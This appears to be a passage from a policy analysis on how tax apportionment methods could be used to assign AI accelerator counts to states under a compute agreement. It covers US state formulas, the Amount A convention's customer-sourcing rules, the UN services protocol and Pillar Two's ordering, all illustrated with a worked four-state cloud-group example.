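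A compute agreement could presume that the majority owner controls a group's chips. The chips would count toward A from the first day, and A could have some of them reassigned only by proving that someone outside the group schedules the jobs and controls access. A would then have a reason to produce the evidence quickly, whereas under a full analysis of control it would gain from delay.

The presumption fails when no owner has a majority. If the group built its next data centre through a company that it owned equally with a partner in D, neither parent could choose the directors alone. The agreement would need a second rule for these ventures, for example that the chips count toward the state of the partner whose staff grant access to them. If both partners' staff grant access, the agreement could divide the chips equally between the two states.

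## Dividing a group's total by formula

Splitting a joint venture's chips equally between two states is a simple formula, and it saves inspectors from having to prove which partner is really in charge. US states normally use a more elaborate formula to divide a company's whole profit, a method called formulary apportionment, which the League of Nations treated as a last resort.

### The three-factor formula

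The traditional American formula gives equal weight to property, payroll and sales:

share of profit = (share of property + share of payroll + share of sales) / 3

A US state that gives property, payroll and sales equal weight can tax 20 percent of a company's profit if it has 30 percent of the company's property, 20 percent of its payroll and 10 percent of its sales.

The formula divides a group's profit without measuring how much each step of the business earned, a question that had baffled the League's economists. Property and payroll represent production and sales represent the market, so the states where the group produces and the states where it sells all get a share. If the formula covers the whole group, the prices its members charge each other also stop mattering. The subsidiary in C could double the rent it charges other members for its chips without changing the group's total profit.

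A formula for compute can count chips as property and replace sales with use. The property factor covers equipment a company uses as well as equipment it owns, so legal title to the chips does not matter. The factor usually leaves out patents and other intangible assets, which have no meaningful location, as Shaviro (2014) points out in *NYU tax policy colloquium week 12*.

| State | Chips | Payroll | Use | Equal weights | Use counted twice | Use only |
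|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A (parent) | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 47.5% | 40% |
| B (host) | 40% | 5% | 5% | 16.7% | 13.75% | 5% |
| C (low-tax hub) | 10% | 5% | 5% | 6.7% | 6.25% | 5% |
| D (market) | 0% | 30% | 50% | 26.7% | 32.5% | 50% |

With equal weights, the formula assigns B about 16,700 accelerators, although B hosts 40,000, and assigns D about 26,700, although D hosts none. Counting use twice moves both figures further from the number of chips each state hosts.

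If the group ships all 40,000 chips from B to C, B's share under equal weights falls to 3.3 percent and C's rises to 20 percent. A's and D's shares stay the same. A location count would move all 40,000 chips from B's total to C's, but the formula moves only a third of them. This gives the group less reason to relocate chips just to change a count.

However, the formula creates other incentives. Shaviro describes the economist Charles McLure's argument that a tax divided this way resembles separate taxes on each factor in the formula. Under a compute ceiling, B would use up part of its allowance by letting the group hire people there. If the group moved 10 percent of its payroll from A to B, B's count would rise by about 3,300 chips even if no chips moved there.

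A state's count can also change because of events abroad. If the group installed 10,000 more chips in A, D's count would rise by about 2,700 even if D's share of payroll and use stayed the same.

### How the common formula came apart

In 1957 the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers who draft model laws for US states, published a model act with the equal-weight formula. The law firm Pillsbury explains that section 18 of the act provided for another method if the standard one didn't fairly represent a company's business in a state. The Multistate Tax Compact, an agreement between US states, included a version of the act and took effect in August 1967, according to the Multistate Tax Commission, which the compact created.

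Iowa had instead used a formula based on sales alone since 1934. It applied this to Moorman, an animal feed manufacturer in neighbouring Illinois that made about 20 percent of its sales in Iowa. For the year ending in March 1968, the sales-only formula gave Iowa 21.9 percent of Moorman's income, compared with 14.1 percent under the three-factor formula. Moorman's tax was 121,363 dollars instead of 81,466. After Illinois introduced its own income tax with a three-factor formula, Moorman argued that the two states were taxing some of the same profit.

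The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Iowa in *Moorman Mfg. Co. v. Bair* (1978). The majority regarded any formula as a rough approximation, which a company could overturn only with clear evidence that the result was out of all proportion to its business in the state. Moorman hadn't shown where it earned its profit. Even if some profit was taxed twice, the majority saw no reason to blame Iowa's formula more than Illinois's. It added that identical formulas wouldn't prevent double taxation if US states disagreed about where a sale takes place, and that Congress could impose uniform rules.

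Justice Powell argued in his dissent that because 44 of the 45 other jurisdictions with a corporate income tax used three factors, Iowa's formula worked as a tariff on goods made elsewhere and a subsidy for Iowa manufacturers that sold outside the state. Justice Blackmun warned that other states might now copy Iowa.

The Tax Foundation lists 37 US states and the District of Columbia as using only sales to divide a company's income for tax year 2026. Florida and Virginia give sales half the weight. Only Alaska, Hawaii, Kansas, New Mexico, North Dakota and Oklahoma still use the equal-weight formula as their main method. Idaho, Montana, New Hampshire, Tennessee and Vermont have moved to sales only since January 2022, when the Federation of Tax Administrators' *State Apportionment of Corporate Income* (2022) listed them as using mixed formulas.

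A sales-only formula lets a US state stop taxing local factories and jobs and collect more from companies that only sell there. A state that keeps the property and payroll factors risks losing investment to neighbours that have dropped them. Some companies also lobbied for the change, but only in certain states. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The "Single Sales Factor" Formula for State Corporate Taxes* (2005) explains that a company gains most when formulas differ and each state taxes it on the factor it has least of there. If every state switched, higher taxes in some states would offset much of what the company saved in others.

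The compact didn't prevent this, even though it gave companies the right to choose the compact's three-factor formula. In *The Gillette Company v. California Franchise Tax Board*, a California court held that the state legislature could take that right away. If the parties to a compute treaty wanted to keep one formula, the treaty would need to be more binding than the compact.

In the cloud group, one state's change of formula can stop the shares from adding up to 100 percent. If A switches to a formula based only on use while the others keep equal weights, the four shares total 90 percent, and 10,000 chips are assigned to no state. If D switches instead, the shares total 123.3 percent. If each state may choose the single factor that suits it best, the four counts total 50,000 chips under a ceiling and 160,000 when a higher count brings benefits.

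Compute negotiators might also drift towards counting use alone. In a ceiling agreement, that rule would give A, B and C lower counts than equal weights would, and only D would lose. American companies are now asking courts for the opposite change. On 3 March 2026, a California court let the meat producer Smithfield use three factors instead of sales alone, according to RSM's *State corporate income tax law changes first quarter 2026* (2026). The TaxProf Blog reports that companies have become more interested in seeking such relief since the ruling.

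A similar exception in a compute agreement would be risky because, under a ceiling on chips, a group and its host government would apply for relief only when the formula overstated their count. Other parties would also need the right to request a higher count.

### Profit that no state taxes

A sales-only formula can leave profit untaxed when the customers' state isn't allowed to tax it. A 1959 US law stops a state from taxing a company's profit on goods sold there if the company only solicits orders in that state. Suppose a manufacturer has its factory and all its staff in one US state, and sells half of its goods there and half in a second state where it only solicits orders. Under a sales-only formula, the first state taxes half of the profit, and the other half, called "nowhere income", goes untaxed. If the formula instead gave equal weight to property, payroll and sales, the first state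 would tax 83 percent of the profit, leaving 17 percent untaxed.

Under a throwback rule, the manufacturer's home state counts the untaxed sales in the second state as its own, and so taxes all of the profit. A throwout rule gets the same result here by leaving those sales out of the total used to calculate the shares. Jaros (2025), in *The Impact of Single Sales Factor Apportionment on State Tax Revenues*, lists 20 US states with throwback rules and one, Maine, with a throwout rule. He notes that nearly half of US states have repealed such rules over the past few decades.

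The Tax Foundation (2024) opposes throwback, arguing that it taxes income in the wrong place and at the wrong rate. It also cites studies that found that revenue fell over time because companies moved away. The concern about companies moving matters less if every state of origin has the same rule, since a company would then gain little by moving from one to another.

In a compute agreement, customers in states that hadn't joined would create the gap. If the parties counted chips by use and D stayed out, half of the group's 100,000 chips would count toward no party. Throwback would assign those chips to the states where they are located. The two developers in D have reserved 25,000 chips in B, so B's count would rise from 5,000 to at least 30,000. Inspectors would need logs to find out where the rest of D's use ran.

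Throwout would be simpler, because it ignores use in D and divides all the chips according to the remaining use. A would be assigned 80,000 chips, and B and C 10,000 each. Nobody would need to trace which chips had served D. But throwback is better for inspection, because it adds those chips to the count of a government that can reach them.

### Whether companies respond to the weights

If a formula works like a tax on payroll, cutting the payroll weight should attract jobs. Goolsbee and Maydew tested this in *Coveting thy neighbor's manufacturing* (2000), using data on US states from 1978 to 1994. They estimated that cutting the weight from a third to a quarter raised manufacturing employment by about 1.1 percent in the average state. Effects on other states offset the gain, so total employment changed by close to zero. Their earlier working paper had put the average state's gain at around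 3 percent.

Merriman (2015), in *A Replication of "Coveting Thy Neighbor's Manufacturing"*, reproduced the most cited estimate of the payroll weight's effect on manufacturing employment but found that it depended on somewhat arbitrary choices about the sample. When he accounted for dependence between observations from the same state, the effect was not statistically significant. More recent data gave similar results.

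In *The U.S. State Experience Under Formulary Apportionment*, Clausing (2016) looked at employment, investment and sales from 1986 to 2012. She found that none of them was sensitive to state corporate tax policy when she included enough control variables, but tax revenue did depend on policy.

Jaros also mentions a 2011 study by Swenson, which followed individual companies in five US states from 2002 to 2008. Sales-only formulas increased employment at locally based companies and reduced it at companies based elsewhere. A study of state totals could miss these effects if they roughly cancelled out.

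Jaros studied taxable profit, which he estimated by dividing each state's corporate tax revenue by its tax rate. On average, this measure rose by 3.6 percent in the year a state switched to a sales-only formula. He then compared six states that switched in 2007 with nine that switched between 2015 and 2018, using data up to 2014. Taxable profit in the early group fell by 29 percent relative to the later group, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. He also compared each of 26 states with a weighted mix of states that hadn't yet switched. Taxable profit rose in both the short and the long run in only two of the 26. Jaros suspects that companies learned to create more nowhere income, but he couldn't measure it directly.

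The evidence that companies move real activity because of the weights is therefore weak, but that doesn't mean AI companies would react as little. Shaviro notes that state tax rates may be too low to justify much planning, although moving between US states is easier than moving between countries. Under a compute ceiling, a count could determine whether a company may install its next cluster, which matters far more than a few percentage points of tax. A large weight on use might also change behaviour faster than anything in these studies, because use moves easily between data centres.

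### The American proposal for cloud income

In January 2025 the US Treasury and the IRS proposed a formula specifically for cloud companies. The usual rule for services looks to where the provider does the work, but a cloud service depends on software written in one place, technicians in another and servers in a third. As the NYSBA Tax Section (2025), a group of New York tax lawyers, explains, the proposal would work out the American part of the income from three factors:

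- **Intangible property**, such as the software behind the service.
- **Personnel**, measured by the pay of employees who do technical or operational work on the service. Deloitte (2025) notes that marketing and finance staff don't count.
- **Tangible property**, such as servers and other hardware.

The calculation adds up the American part of all three factors and divides it by their worldwide total, as Bloomberg Law's *Digital Content, Cloud Rules See Mostly Clear Skies Ahead* explains. This gives the most expensive factor the most weight, unlike averaging three percentages.

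Suppose the cloud group spends 600 million euros a year on software, all in A, and 200 million on technical staff, who are spread across the four states like the rest of its payroll. Its 100,000 chips cost 4 billion euros, which it writes off over four years at 1 billion a year. If a compute agreement applied the same arithmetic to all four states, the result would be:

| State | Software (million euros) | Technical staff | Chips | Total | Share |
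|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 600 | 120 | 500 | 1,220 | 67.8% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 400 | 410 | 22.8% |
| C | 0 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 6.1% |
| D | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 3.3% |

D's share is small because the formula ignores customers. B's share depends on what the group spends elsewhere. If software costs in A tripled, B's share would fall from 22.8 to 13.7 percent, even with all 40,000 chips still running in B. The proposal itself wouldn't separate B from C or D, because it treats everything outside the American share as foreign income.

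The proposal also assesses each company separately, generally leaving out the staff and assets of related companies, though the Treasury was still studying the issue (KPMG, 2025). If the parent bought a complete hosting service from a subsidiary in B, the parent's calculation would normally exclude the subsidiary's machines and technicians. A compute formula would have to cover the whole group to include them.

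The NFTC (2025), an American business association, called the formula novel in its April 2025 comments to the Treasury. In 2026 the formula still appears to be only a proposal. It would apply to tax years beginning on or after the date of the final regulations, so the design is useful but has not yet been tested in practice.

### Common formulas in Canada and Europe

Canada's provinces have kept a common formula based on sales and wages. *Taxing Multinational Enterprises* cites a 2004 study by Mintz and Smart that found substantially less income shifting where companies divided their profit between provinces this way. In the running example, weighting payroll and use equally would give A 50 percent, D 40 percent, and B and C 5 percent each. A common formula can therefore last and still be nearly useless as a guide to where chips are.

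In 2011 the European Commission proposed the Common Consolidated Corporate Tax Base (CCCTB), which would have pooled a group's profit within the EU and divided it by tangible assets, labour and sales. Half of the labour factor was payroll and half was the number of employees. In the running example, staff and payroll are distributed in the same way, so the CCCTB would give the same result as the American formula with equal weights.

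The split mattered much more in Europe, where wages differ widely between countries. *Taxing Multinational Enterprises* reports a simulation by Cobham and Loretz that used company accounts from 2003 to 2011. Dividing group profits by number of employees would have raised Romania's tax base by 160 percent, while dividing them by payroll would have cut it by 13 percent. Luxembourg would have lost about 80 percent of its base under either measure. The researchers advise great caution because the data left out most tax havens and developing countries. Still, the figures suggest why a common formula was hard to agree on, since every member state must consent to EU tax directives.

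The Commission relaunched the CCCTB in 2016 with a clause that allowed another method when the formula gave an unfair result. Member states didn't adopt that version either. In September 2023 the Commission replaced it with Business in Europe: Framework for Income Taxation (BEFIT), a proposal that has not become law. BEFIT would also pool the results of large groups. During a transition period, each company would receive a share based on its average taxable profit over the previous three years.

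The transition rule would have postponed the argument over weights by keeping roughly the existing division. A compute agreement could do the same by basing each state's share on where chips were located in past years. That might persuade A and B to join, but D would start with nothing, and groups would have a reason to build quickly before the reference years ended.

There is no worldwide formula for corporate profit either. Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026) argues for one because it sees the separate companies in a multinational as parts of a single business. A US Treasury economist's study, Tax Notes' *OTA Paper Considers States' Experience Regarding Formula Apportionment*, concluded that it would be premature to replace the arm's length principle in this way. (The global minimum tax does use a narrower key, based on staff and tangible assets,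 in one of its rules.)

### Chips assigned to a state that has none

A formula gives shares that add up to 100 percent if every state uses the same weights and definitions, which is an advantage over separate claims based on location, title and control. But the equal-weight formula assigns about 26,700 accelerators to D without identifying particular machines, and no inspector could find them there.

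This matters little for tax, because D can collect money on its share of the profit without entering a building in B. But under a compute ceiling, D would have to lower a count that it barely controls. It could forbid its customers to use the service, but if customers in A took over all of that capacity, D would still have 10,000 chips on its count because of the group's staff in D. Meanwhile, B could switch off 40,000 chips, although the formula held it responsible for fewer than half of them.

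A formula would also make hidden chips harder to catch. If chips were counted by location and the group hid 10,000 in B, only B's total would fall, and the other states would have a reason to object. Under the equal-weight formula, hiding the same chips would lower B's count by about 3,700, A's by 3,300, D's by 2,700 and C's by 300. Every state would get more room under its ceiling, so none would have much reason to complain.

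The formula is more suitable for sharing costs or benefits. Suppose the parties needed $100 million a year for inspectors and used the formula to divide the cost attributable to each cloud group's operations. If this group's operations accounted for $6 million, A would pay $3 million, D $1.6 million, B $1 million and C $400,000. D can pay its bill without having any chips, and it seems fair for a state whose customers use half of the compute to contribute. The parties could also use a formula to divide voting rights or future purchases of chips.

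A record of who controls AI compute should not use a formula, because an average of property, payroll and use does not show who operates the compute or which state hosts it.

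## Assigning by the customer's location

The equal-weight formula assigns about 26,700 accelerators to D because it averages use with chips and payroll. Counting customers alone would assign D 50,000. Governments have discussed a similar customer-based claim to corporate profit for more than a decade, and in 2023 the OECD published detailed rules for deciding where a company's customers are. No state applies those rules yet, because the treaty that contains them has never opened for signature.

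### Why market states asked for a claim

Under the permanent establishment test, D may collect nothing from a cloud company that earns billions from customers there. *Submission on Workstream II* (2026), from the G-24, a group of developing countries, argues that digitalisation has fundamentally changed the basis for taxing services.

Action 1 of the BEPS project dealt with this problem. Its 2015 final report considered three remedies: a tax on payments to foreign digital sellers, a levy on their revenue, and a new kind of nexus called significant economic presence. A company had such a presence if it earned enough revenue in a state and showed other signs of a lasting link with its market, such as a local web address, prices in the local currency or a large number of users. The OECD recommended none of these remedies but said states could adopt them in domestic law if their treaties allowed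 it.

India added a significant economic presence rule to its law in 2018 and set the thresholds in 2021. A foreign company meets the test if it receives more than 20 million rupees a year from transactions with people in India, or deals continuously with at least 300,000 users there. Nigeria's 2020 order set a threshold of 25 million naira in annual turnover from digital business. It also covered companies that used a Nigerian web address or adapted their sites to Nigerian customers, for example by showing prices in naira. But a company from a treaty country can still rely on the permanent establishment test, so market states also needed to change the treaties.

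These tests would work poorly in a compute agreement. A developer training one large model may use more compute than 300,000 people asking a chatbot questions, and a group can quickly change the currency on its website. The tests also determine only whether a state has a claim, not how much it should get.

### How much profit Amount A moves

*The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, which the OECD published in October 2023, covers groups with yearly revenue above 20 billion euros and profit before tax above 10 percent of revenue. A group that was outside the rules for the previous two years must also have had a profit margin above 10 percent in at least two of the previous four years, and above 10 percent over five years taken together, so one unusually good year doesn't bring it in. The parties would review the convention after seven years, and the revenue threshold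 would fall to 10 billion euros if they judged it a success.

A market state has nexus once the group earns 1 million euros there in a year, or 250,000 euros if the state's GDP is below 40 billion euros. The group needs no staff, website or minimum number of users there.

Suppose the cloud group has revenue of 30 billion euros and profit of 9 billion. The convention leaves the first 10 percent of revenue alone and moves a quarter of the profit above that level:

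(9 billion − 10% × 30 billion) × 25% = 1.5 billion euros

Each state with nexus receives a share in proportion to the revenue that arises there. D's customers provide half the revenue, so D may tax 750 million euros of profit. A may tax 600 million, and B and C may tax 75 million each. At a 25 percent tax rate, D would collect about 188 million. The older rules still determine where the other 7.5 billion of profit is taxed.

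D might get less, because the group has staff there and probably reports some profit there already. Suppose the group spends 5 billion euros a year on payroll and 1 billion on depreciation. The convention treats profit equal to 10 percent of revenue as ordinary, which here is 3 billion euros, or 50 percent of payroll and depreciation. D has 1.5 billion of the payroll and no chips, so the first 750 million of profit in D is ordinary. If the group already reports 1.2 billion there, the remaining 450 million is excess, and the convention subtracts 90 percent of that from D's share. D is left with 345 million.

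The subtraction is normally 35 percent of the excess, or 25 percent in poorer states. The 90 percent rate applies where payroll and depreciation are low compared with local sales, which is common in states with many customers and little equipment. Brazil, Colombia and India objected to this rule in the published text.

D's share also depends on which other states join the convention. Some states, mainly those where the group earns an unusually high return on its payroll and depreciation, have to give the group relief so that it doesn't pay tax twice. If one of them stays out of the convention but has an ordinary tax treaty with D, D's taxable amount shrinks. For example, if A stayed out and A's share of the relief was 80 percent, D could tax only 150 million of its original 750 million. This reduction protects companies from double taxation, but a compute ceiling shouldn't reduce D's count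 merely because A hasn't joined, since D's customers would still be using the same chips.

### Working out where a cloud customer is

The group has to sort its revenue into categories before it can assign any of it to a state. The convention tells it to look at the substance of each transaction and to ignore its legal form. There are special rules for advertising, online marketplaces, transport and several other activities, and a final category for every service that they leave out. Revenue in this last category arises where the customer uses the service. The sourcing rules don't mention cloud computing by name, but this is probably where it belongs. (An OECD design from 2020 did name it. The chapter *Scope* listed cloud computing among the automated digital services that Amount A would cover.)

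The convention, however, treats the lease of any tangible property as a "location-specific" service and assigns the revenue to the state where the property is. Two developers in D have taken 25,000 of the chips in B under long contracts that the accounting test would classify as leases. If tax officers also classified them as leases, the revenue would arise in B. Under a compute agreement that counts chips by operator, the same classification would move the chips from A's count to D's. A drafter who borrows both rules should therefore check how classifying a contract as a lease affects the result under each.

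Once the group has a category, it looks for a reliable indicator of the customer's location. Information counts as reliable if the group already uses it for business or legal purposes, if an outside company collected it for its own purposes and it confirms the result, or if two indicators on the convention's list point to the same state. The group can also ask a panel of tax officials to approve another indicator in advance. The convention doesn't rank the indicators within each list.

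| Type of cloud customer | Indicators on the list | If none is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Billing address, user profile, telephone dialling code | Each state's share of world GDP |
| Large customer | The customer's own report of where it uses the service, or the place named in the contract | Where multinationals from the customer's home state have their employees |
| Reseller | Reports from the final customer or the reseller, or the reseller's location if it probably sells only there | Each state's share of world GDP |

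The methods in the last column are called allocation keys. To use one for a large customer or a reseller, the group must show that it took reasonable steps to find a reliable indicator, and must leave out states where it could not reasonably have earned the revenue. In its 2022 draft, *Pillar One*, the OECD said it wanted to balance accuracy against the cost of compliance, using the keys as a back-stop that gives a reasonable approximation.

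Companies still thought the draft asked for too much. The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, complained that some indicators required firms to collect customer information they would never otherwise ask for. It wanted to reuse data that companies already gather for sales taxes. The 2023 text partly allows this by accepting information that a group relies on to meet other legal duties. In its 2020 chapter *Revenue sourcing rules*, the OECD had already decided against requiring a record of every transaction, partly because of privacy. It proposed that tax authorities instead check the group's internal controls, the totals and a sample of the underlying data.

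### Large customers and resellers

A customer counts as large if it pays the group more than 100 million euros a year, or if it pays more than 20 million and is among the group's 200 largest customers for such services. A developer with a big training cluster would easily qualify. A billing address is weak evidence of where such a company works, so under the convention the group asks the customer or looks at the contract.

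The fallback is much cruder because it uses published statistics on all the large multinationals from the customer's home state instead of data on the customer itself. Suppose large multinationals from D have 60 percent of their employees in D, 30 percent in A and 10 percent in B. If the developer with 20,000 chips in B never says where it uses them, the key assigns 12,000 to D, 6,000 to A and 2,000 to B, even if all the developer's staff work in D. If those statistics aren't available either, half of the revenue goes to the home state of the customer's parent company, and the other half is split among states in proportion to GDP.

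This matters more under a compute ceiling than in tax. The developer doesn't pay the group's tax on Amount A, so it has little reason to lie about where it uses the service. But a ceiling could stop the developer's next training run, and in this example its silence would reduce D's count by 8,000 chips. A compute agreement could keep the convention's special treatment of large customers and reverse the fallback, so that all the chips count toward the parent company's state until the customer proves otherwise.

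The convention looks through a reseller to its customers only if the reseller buys the service on condition that it will pass it on. A company that uses cloud computing to build its own product counts as an ordinary or large customer, and the location of its users doesn't matter. Suppose a developer in A rents 10,000 of the group's chips to run a chatbot, and everyone who uses the chatbot lives in D. The revenue from those chips arises in A, or wherever else the developer uses the computing. That is sensible for a ceiling on developers, because the chatbot's users in D don't decide what the chips do. It would be less sensible if the agreement were meant to measure which populations benefit from AI.

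### Counting the chips by use

A count by use should measure hours of chip time, not revenue. If customers in D used half of the hours and paid 3 euros an hour while everyone else paid 2, D would have 60 percent of the revenue.

Customers can also appear to be somewhere else. A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through a server in another state, so the group sees that server's internet address instead of the user's own. Foreign billing companies and resellers can mislead the group too. The table gives an example of each:

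- Customers in D who use 5,000 chips connect through a VPN server in C, and the group relies on internet addresses.
- The developer with 20,000 chips has a subsidiary in C sign the contract and pay the bills.
- An independent reseller in A buys the use of 10,000 chips and sells all of it to customers in D.

| State | Actual use | VPN | Billing company in C | Reseller in A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
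| A | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| B | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| C | 5,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| D | 50,000 | 45,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |

The convention's lists reduce the first problem because they don't include internet addresses for cloud services, though they do for online advertising, where the relevant person is whoever sees the advertisement. Using a false billing address takes more effort than using a VPN because the customer also needs a way to pay from that location, but a company with foreign subsidiaries already has one. The special rule for large customers is meant to catch the second case, but it relies on the developer answering honestly. The third case depends on the reseller's reports.

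Errors like these cost little in tax revenue. If the cloud group wrongly places 1 million euros of revenue in C instead of D, D loses the right to tax 50,000 euros of profit, which is worth 12,500 euros at a 25 percent rate. In a chip count, however, each misplaced accelerator reduces D's total by a whole accelerator. Under the convention, groups could also assign all their revenue from services like cloud computing by GDP for their first three years. If D had 2 percent of world GDP, this method would assign it 2,000 chips instead of 50,000. If a group had taken reasonable measures to apply the rules, tax authorities couldn't correct its sourcing for those three years or the next three.

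A compute agreement could tolerate more error if it gave customers' use only a small weight, as Amount A does. In the example, Amount A moves 1.5 billion of the group's 9 billion in profit, or one-sixth. Counting one-sixth of the chips by use and the rest by location would assign about 48,300 to A, 34,200 to B, 9,200 to C and 8,300 to D. The second developer's billing company would then shift the assignment of about 3,300 chips from D to C, instead of 20,000. This might be a reasonable compromise for sharing benefits, since D receives something and B keeps most of its claim. If the agreement set a ceiling instead, this method would have the same fault as the three-factor formula, because chips that D's government can't inspect would count toward D's limit.

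A ceiling could avoid most of these errors by using the size threshold suggested for cloud contracts and assigning customers above it to their parent company's state. If the two developers in D were the only customers above the threshold, D would count 25,000 chips and A the other 75,000, and nobody would need to find out where millions of chatbot users live.

### Why the convention has not opened for signature

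The convention would have reallocated about 200 billion dollars of profit and raised 17 to 32 billion dollars of extra tax revenue a year, according to the official estimates reported in *Multilateral convention brings pillar one another step closer to implementation* (2023) by ICAEW, a British accountancy body. In return, market states would have given up their national taxes on digital revenue.

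But the convention can't take effect without the United States. At least 30 states must ratify it, and together they must hold at least 600 of the 999 points that an annex assigns. The points roughly follow where the covered groups have their parent companies. The United States has 486, China 94, Hong Kong 88, France 56 and the United Kingdom 49. The other states have 513 points in total without the United States, so they would fall short even if they all ratified. Only a conference of the members could update the points, and it first meets after the convention has entered into force.

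This rule existed because American groups would be taxed twice on the same profit if they paid new taxes abroad and the United States gave no relief. The rule also made the project depend on American politics, and a treaty normally needs a two-thirds majority in the US Senate.

Another dispute was about Amount B, a separate part of Pillar One that would set standard profit margins for companies that do routine marketing and distribution for their group. According to International Tax Review's *Amount B reservations holding up pillar one agreement, OECD reveals*, only one member objected to the Amount A convention, and its concerns were about Amount B. The negotiators therefore seem to have come close to agreeing on the text, though agreement wouldn't guarantee ratification.

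On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum declaring that the previous administration's commitments on the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted them. By late 2026 the convention still hadn't opened for signature. Other states could remove the American veto only by changing the points or the threshold, and many would hesitate while most of the affected companies are American.

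A similar rule in a compute agreement would give the United States an even larger veto. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States can reach about 76 percent of the world's compute through either the compute's location or its operator. If points were assigned in proportion to that share, any threshold above 24 percent would require American ratification. This may be unavoidable for a ceiling, since other states would have little reason to limit themselves while the largest holder of chips stayed out. A registry or a system for sharing benefits could start with fewer members, so drafters should probably put those parts in a separate agreement with a lower threshold.

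### The United Nations draft

Countries dissatisfied with the OECD's process have moved part of the debate to the United Nations. A committee there is negotiating a framework convention on tax and a first protocol on income from cross-border services in a digitalised economy (United Nations, *Workstream II Co-Leads' Draft Issues Note*, 2025). The committee is due to submit both to the General Assembly in the second half of 2027.

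The official leading work on the protocol published a full draft on 20 July 2026. *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, from ICTD, a research centre on tax in developing countries, describes it as a stand-alone treaty of 21 articles and says it probably doesn't reflect the views of every country. According to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026), the draft would give source states new rights to tax fees for services, automated digital services and insurance premiums. The negotiators still have to agree on the rates.

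Much of the wording comes from the 2025 version of the UN model treaty, which has a single article on fees for services. That article grew out of a plan in the United Nations' *Taxation issues related to the digitalized and globalized economy* (2024) to combine two older articles, on fees for technical services and on independent professionals. Since 2021 the UN model has also had an article on automated digital services, which names cloud computing. It lets a state tax a payment for such a service because the customer who pays is resident there, even if the provider has no premises there.

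This approach is much simpler than Amount A. D doesn't need to know the group's worldwide profit, and most of its business customers could withhold the tax when they pay their bills. If D's customers paid the group 15 billion euros a year and the rate were 3 percent, D would collect 450 million. That is more than twice the 188 million it would get from Amount A before adjustments, and D would collect it even in years when the group made a loss. However, a rule based on the payer is easy to manipulate in a compute count. The developer that sends its bills to a subsidiary in C would move all 20,000 of its chips to C's count, because the rule includes no check on where the developer really works.

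The draft could also let more than one state claim to be the source. Pinner (2026) reports in *Nations Concerned By Nexus For Service Fees In UN Tax Pact* that some countries worried about overlapping claims under its nexus rules during the August 2026 negotiations in New York. Tax Justice Network's *Fifth Session Summary Report* (2026) covers separate articles on fees for services, automated digital services and physical presence, which could conflict. If a customer in D pays for work that the group's technicians do in B, D could claim the fee because the payer is there, and B because the work is done there. Claims to chips would overlap in the same way if an agreement gave B a claim by location and D a claim by customer without setting which claim comes first. The 25,000 chips that D's developers have reserved in B would then count twice.

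Countries also disagree about how much of the protocol a state may refuse. *Inputs on Workstream II on Taxation of Services* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, opposes opt-outs from the main articles on taxing rights and would allow them only on matters such as rates and timelines. The OECD's convention went further and allowed no reservations. A treaty without opt-outs gives every member the same rules but may attract fewer members. However, an opt-out does more damage under a compute ceiling than in a tax treaty, because a state that refuses to count its developers' chips gains room for more. The South Centre's position therefore seems right for compute, which would give states some freedom over reporting dates but not over which chips they must count.

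AI services will keep changing after any text is final. The South Centre wants the protocol to cover all cross-border services, not just technical and digital ones, which should include AI without naming it. Tax Justice Network's *Submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services* (2026) asks for the Meeting of the Parties to have the power to interpret the definitions. A compute agreement could use a similar body to decide how to treat new kinds of contract, such as one in which an AI agent rents chips from several providers on a customer's behalf. The same submission asks for more work on dividing net profit by formula, so at least some participants don't see a tax on payments as the final answer.

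PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026) reported after the August session that major differences remained over taxing rights, existing treaties and the freedom to opt out. Negotiators expected revised drafts before the next session, in Nairobi from 30 November. Unlike Amount A, a protocol that lets each state tax payments leaving its territory could be useful to a group of willing states even if the United States did not join. But existing treaties with non-members would limit what those states could tax, and American companies would be among the main payers.

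## Making sure that some state counts every chip

A treaty can give D the right to tax cloud fees, but D doesn't have to use it. If D charges nothing, the fees may go untaxed, or A may tax them lightly. Pillar Two, the 15 percent global minimum tax, deals with this by putting states in a fixed order. Each state may collect whatever part of the minimum the states ahead of it haven't collected.

### The order of claims

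The model rules are in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021). They apply to groups with yearly revenue of at least 750 million euros, which must work out their tax rate separately for each state where they operate. If the rate in a state is below 15 percent, the group owes a top-up tax on its profit there. States may collect it in this order:

1. The state where the profit arises may collect it through a domestic minimum tax.
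2. The state of the group's top company may collect what is left, under the income inclusion rule. If that state has no such rule, the state of a holding company lower down in the group may collect instead.
3. The remaining states may share any balance under the undertaxed profits rule, for example by refusing the group's local companies some of their usual tax deductions.

Under this order, a domestic minimum tax reduces what the parent state can charge, and the parent state's charge reduces what is left for all other states. No state needs another's consent, but each has to know what the others have charged. Tax offices exchange returns partly to share this information.

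The remaining states divide the balance by a formula:

share = 50% × (staff in the state / staff in all participating states) + 50% × (tangible assets in the state / tangible assets in all participating states)

A state participates if it has a qualifying undertaxed profits rule in force. The formula counts only staff and assets in participating states, so the shares always add up to 100 percent, unlike those under the American state formulas. If a state fails to collect its share from a group, it gets no share in later years until it has collected it, and the other participating states divide the share it would have had.

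The order still has a gap because the parent state's claim covers only the parent's share of a subsidiary. If outside investors own 20 percent, the parent state charges 80 percent of the top-up tax, and nobody collects the rest unless the subsidiary's own state does. If such a subsidiary had 10,000 chips, a compute rule that copied this would leave 2,000 uncounted.

### A top-up tax in C

Suppose the leasing subsidiary in C reports 300 million euros of profit and pays 5 percent tax on it. The group's payroll in C is 250 million euros, and suppose the group may also count 200 million euros of equipment there. Before calculating the top-up tax, the group deducts 5 percent of its payroll and 5 percent of its tangible assets from the profit, which here comes to 22.5 million. (The percentages are higher during a transition period.)

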